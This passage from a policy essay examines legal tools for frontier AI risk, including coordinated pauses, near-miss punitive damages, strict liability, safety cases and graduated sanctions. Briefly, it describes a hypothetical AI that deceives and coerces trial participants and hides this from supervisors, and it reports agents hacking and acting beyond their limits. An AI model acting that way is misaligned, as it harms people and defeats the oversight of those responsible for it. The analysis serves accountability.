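A developer can follow every rule and still build a model with a dangerous ability, so a pause of this kind isn't a punishment. The penalty has to fall on a developer that refuses to stop. If the pause rested only on a public promise, that developer would face only criticism, which xAI endured for six months over a much less demanding commitment. A contract between developers could set damages for carrying on, but competitors who agree to stop work at the same time risk breaking antitrust law. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* quotes Senator Josh Hawley rejecting an antitrust exemption for AI companies. A law could make every developer stop without an agreement among competitors,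 but Congress would have to pass it.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would test every model that used more than a set amount of computing power, at intervals during its development. Governments would have to halt any model whose risk an institute found unacceptable. Both the United States and China would have to join.

The tests may not be reliable enough to justify stopping a whole industry. Changing the wording of a prompt can change the result, and nobody can list in advance every ability that might cause harm. The UK's institute has said that its tests can't certify a model as safe. Tests can also raise false alarms. Luca Righetti, as summarised by Scholefield and colleagues, argues that a model without the tested ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that has it may still be harmless. Anthropic ran into this problem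 with its quick tests of biological knowledge.

False alarms are more disruptive when every developer pauses in response. Suppose that five developers each test four models a year, and that each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A developer that paused only for its own results would pause needlessly once every five years on average. If all five paused together, each would do so once a year. A developer also has a reason to test less rigorously if a bad result would halt its own work and anger its rivals.

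Someone other than the developer therefore has to see the results and check that everyone has stopped. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that cloud companies report how much computing power their customers use, and that inspectors visit data centres. But high usage would not prove that a developer had broken the pause, because the developer would still need chips to serve its existing customers. Methods for telling what a chip is doing need more research.

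OpenAI has since proposed something similar, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. It wants developers to agree on limits to how far models may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. It did not specify the first limit. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easier to measure than skill at hacking, but it is a poor indicator of which dangerous things a model can do.

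### Damages for near misses

An AI disaster could cost more than the company responsible can pay, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making the company pay before such a disaster happens. If an AI system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an uninsurable one, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk to the compensation for the small harm.

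In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average:

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

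Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages in addition to the $100,000. The companies responsible would pay $2.01 billion instead of $10 million. The penalty depends on the danger the failure revealed, so even a first offence could cost billions.

Punitive damages of $2 billion cover a deployment's $2 billion of risk only if every such deployment ends in a lawsuit. If one in ten does, a company expects to pay an average of $200 million per deployment. The award would have to be $20 billion to cover the risk, and few companies could pay that. Weil accepts that his plan works badly if developers expect few near misses.

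He therefore proposes that legislators require liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities. A company could deploy a model only if an insurer would cover it or investors provided enough capital to go without insurance. This would make developers pay for risk before anything went wrong. But insurers already exclude AI from ordinary policies, so the rule might favour the few companies rich enough to insure themselves.

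Developers could also train their models to avoid the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. In the discussion under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of the law review article behind the proposal, Weil answers that the formula should yield high damages only if the precautions that could have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

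Existing law is a serious obstacle to Weil's plan. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The punitive award in Weil's example is also 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that ratios above single digits would rarely be constitutional. Weil thinks legislators are more likely than courts to adopt the plan. A statute could remove the first two obstacles, but not the constitutional limit.

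The jury would also have to estimate the risk and multiply it by a trillion dollars. The punitive award would fall to $200 million if the estimate were 0.02% and rise to $20 billion if it were 2%. Weil replies that every safety policy relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. That is true, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release only has to judge whether the risk is above a limit.

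Finally, near-miss damages require a victim to notice the harm, trace it to a particular system and sue. The alarms inside OpenAI in May and June 2026 had no known outside victim, and Hugging Face chose to cooperate with the company after the July attack. The Institute for Law & AI adds a harm that no victim could trace, in which one developer's progress pushes its rivals to hurry and take less care.

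### Strict liability

Weil would combine near-miss damages with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares strict liability to owning a tiger, where in many places the owner is responsible for anyone the animal hurts, whatever precautions the owner took.

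According to Kahn, the idea was gaining support in October 2026, as AI companies disclosed more incidents involving rogue agents. Anthropic had just revealed that one of its agents had tried to fill in US visa applications months earlier. The White House then ordered frontier developers to disclose such incidents immediately and help the affected organisations. That should help victims find out whom to sue.

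Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. This is hard when nobody knows how to make these systems reliable, and courts don't count "not building the system" as a precaution. Strict liability removes that requirement. Weil argues that it would also encourage developers to look for new safeguards, whereas negligence law only requires them to use established ones.

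Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. The threat to open-source AI arises because a developer that publishes a model's weights can't control what strangers do with them. Strict liability on its own also does little about near misses. OpenAI would have had to pay for Hugging Face's repairs, but not for the much greater harm that its agents could have done by tampering with popular models.

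Some members of Congress have proposed milder rules. The bill that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced in October would make developers liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking by an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. The bill still requires fault, though the penalties could be criminal. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft from March, however, includes strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). On 7 October a House Democrat released another draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Grande's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026).

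### Safety cases and prior approval

Under prior approval, a developer must show that a system is safe enough before going ahead, so the regulator doesn't have to prove a breach first. The developer would do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer identifies the hazards, works out how each could lead to harm, and gives evidence that its safeguards keep the risk below a limit.

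A nuclear reactor's risk limit can be a number, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Nobody can reliably calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model.

OpenAI supported a version of this idea after the Hugging Face attack. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

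OpenAI's guidelines let its own staff stop a training run. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, a team member must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time.

OpenAI had announced a similar rule in August, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The rule would probably have helped on 27 June, when staff let a hacking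 test continue after an alert.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company required one safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before public release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. But all the reviewers belong to the company or the foundation that controls it, so no outsider can refuse permission.

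OpenAI had proposed a much weaker role for the government in its June blueprint for a federal law. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. But it could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) argues that an evaluation like this doesn't really control whether a model is released. It would have the least effect when CAISI was overloaded, and holding the company liable afterwards wouldn't undo a catastrophe. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of allowing the release automatically.

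One senior leader could veto a training run at OpenAI, but under OpenAI's blueprint the US government couldn't block a release. OpenAI wrote the blueprint before the Hugging Face attack, so it may want a stronger law now. Khan also sees a legitimate reason for the limit, since a power to block releases would put a single government censor between a company and the public.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model, only with a judge's approval, if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Outside evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours, and only the Commerce Department could take the case to court, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

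Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that negotiators have discussed letting the government block a release first, after which the company could challenge the decision in court. Court cases take time, and the model would probably stay off the market until the judge ruled. Under Anthropic's draft, it could stay in use during that period.

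Under both plans, a developer could release a model unless the government objected, so neither requires full prior approval. The Senate plan comes closer, since the commerce secretary could also demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in auditors. But Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes the measure as unlikely to become law, partly because Trump suggested he wouldn't sign it.

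The biggest problem with prior approval is that nobody knows what a convincing safety case for a frontier model looks like. Weil notes that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but that no rules short of a ban above some capability level would ensure the same for AI. A strict regulator might therefore reject every safety case, and a lenient one might approve any that is well written. Khan adds that no agreed tests exist for loss of control, and that a credible evaluator would need to hire people who have worked for the leading developers.

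Requiring a safety case has a practical advantage even if the case is imperfect, because a developer can't proceed without one. Under California's law, a missing document only gives the state a reason to investigate. With a safety case requirement, the regulator would still have to find developers that trained models without applying and check that the evidence in each application was true. Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* recommends combining company disclosures, outside assessment and whistleblower protection, since each can miss things.

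### A ladder of procedural breaches

A regulator that can't judge every safety case well could concentrate on developers that fail to take the steps they promised. ARI wants federal law to include penalties, independent checks and a clear procedure for pausing a model in the most serious cases, but its summary doesn't set out the stages in between. The sequence of sanctions below is one possible way to fill them in, and its time limits are illustrative.

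| Breach | Penalty | Who decides | How the developer regains its standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a finished risk assessment late | Published notice, with a fine for repeats | Regulator's staff | Publish the assessment |
| Omitting the assessment after doing the tests | Outside audit at the developer's expense | Head of the regulator | Publish the assessment and fix the problems the auditor finds |
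| Skipping required tests, or training without promised safeguards | Suspension of the release or training run | Head of the regulator, then a judge within seven days | Pass an inspection and submit a safety case |

Calder, an invented developer, promises to publish a risk assessment on the day it releases each model. In March it publishes one 19 days late. The regulator asks for the internal version and finds that Calder's managers read it before approving the release, so the delay didn't affect their decision. The regulator publishes a notice naming Calder and describing the breach. Calder gained almost nothing by being late, so the notice is probably enough of a penalty.

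In June, Calder releases another model and publishes no assessment. The regulator gives it 48 hours to produce its test results. Calder can do this because it ran the tests but never wrote them up. The results show no dangerous abilities, so the model stays on sale, but the regulator orders an outside audit, which costs Calder much more than writing the assessment would have.

The regulator chooses the auditor, since one hired by Calder would have a reason to be lenient. Khan points out that government inspectors could also do this work, as there are only about five frontier developers. The audit covers Calder's next training run as well as the June model, because a company that neglects its paperwork may be neglecting other things.

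If Calder had been unable to produce any test results, the regulator would have skipped the audit step and suspended the release, because Calder would have been selling a model without knowing what it could do. The suspension would have lasted until Calder tested the model and showed that its safeguards were adequate.

In October, the auditor discovers that Calder is training a more capable model on computers that can reach the internet, despite its promise to isolate them. The regulator suspends the run the same day. It would do this even if Calder had a clean record, because continuing the run is dangerous. Suppose each month of unprotected training carries a 1% chance of unrecoverable harm. If the regulator spent one month on a notice and three on an audit before suspending the run, the total chance would be about 3.9%. If it stopped the run within two days, the chance would be less than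 0.1%.

The head of the regulator can suspend the run for only seven days. A longer suspension needs the approval of a judge who has seen the evidence and heard from Calder. Anthropic's draft would require the judge's approval first, which protects Calder better against a mistaken or vindictive order but lets the run continue until the judge rules. Calder's competitors have no vote, which avoids the antitrust problem. A law could stop the run even sooner by making OpenAI's 30-minute rule a legal duty, so that Calder would have to pause before the regulator knew about the problem.

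During the suspension, Calder keeps the partly trained model in secure storage and goes on selling its older products. To resume training, it has to cut the internet connection and let inspectors test the isolation. It must also submit a safety case that explains how the failure happened and whether the model used the connection. If it did, better isolation may not be enough, because the model could have left stolen passwords or tools outside the company.

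The regulator has 30 days to accept or reject the safety case. If it needs longer, it must ask the judge for an extension. This prevents an overworked agency from letting the run resume by default or blocking it indefinitely. Once Calder has permission to resume, it trains under quarterly inspections for a year. After two years without another breach, it returns to the bottom of the sanctions ladder.

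Calder also pays a fine large enough to make skipping the isolation unprofitable. Brundage supports pairing fines with incentives for honest reporting. If Calder had itself reported the open connection, the regulator could have reduced the fine, but it should still have suspended the run because the danger would have been the same.

The graduated sanctions have a serious gap if Calder writes its own commitments, because it could delete the isolation requirement in September, before the training run. The government would therefore have to set minimum safeguards, as ARI recommends, or keep old commitments in force for models already in training. Even then, the sanctions wouldn't cover a danger that neither Calder nor the government had thought to test for.

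More serious breaches are also harder to detect. Anyone can see that an assessment is late or missing, but only an employee or someone with access to Calder's systems could have found the open connection. The auditor was there because Calder had already omitted an assessment. A developer that published everything on time would not have been audited, so the regulator also needs to inspect training runs at random, including those of developers with clean records.
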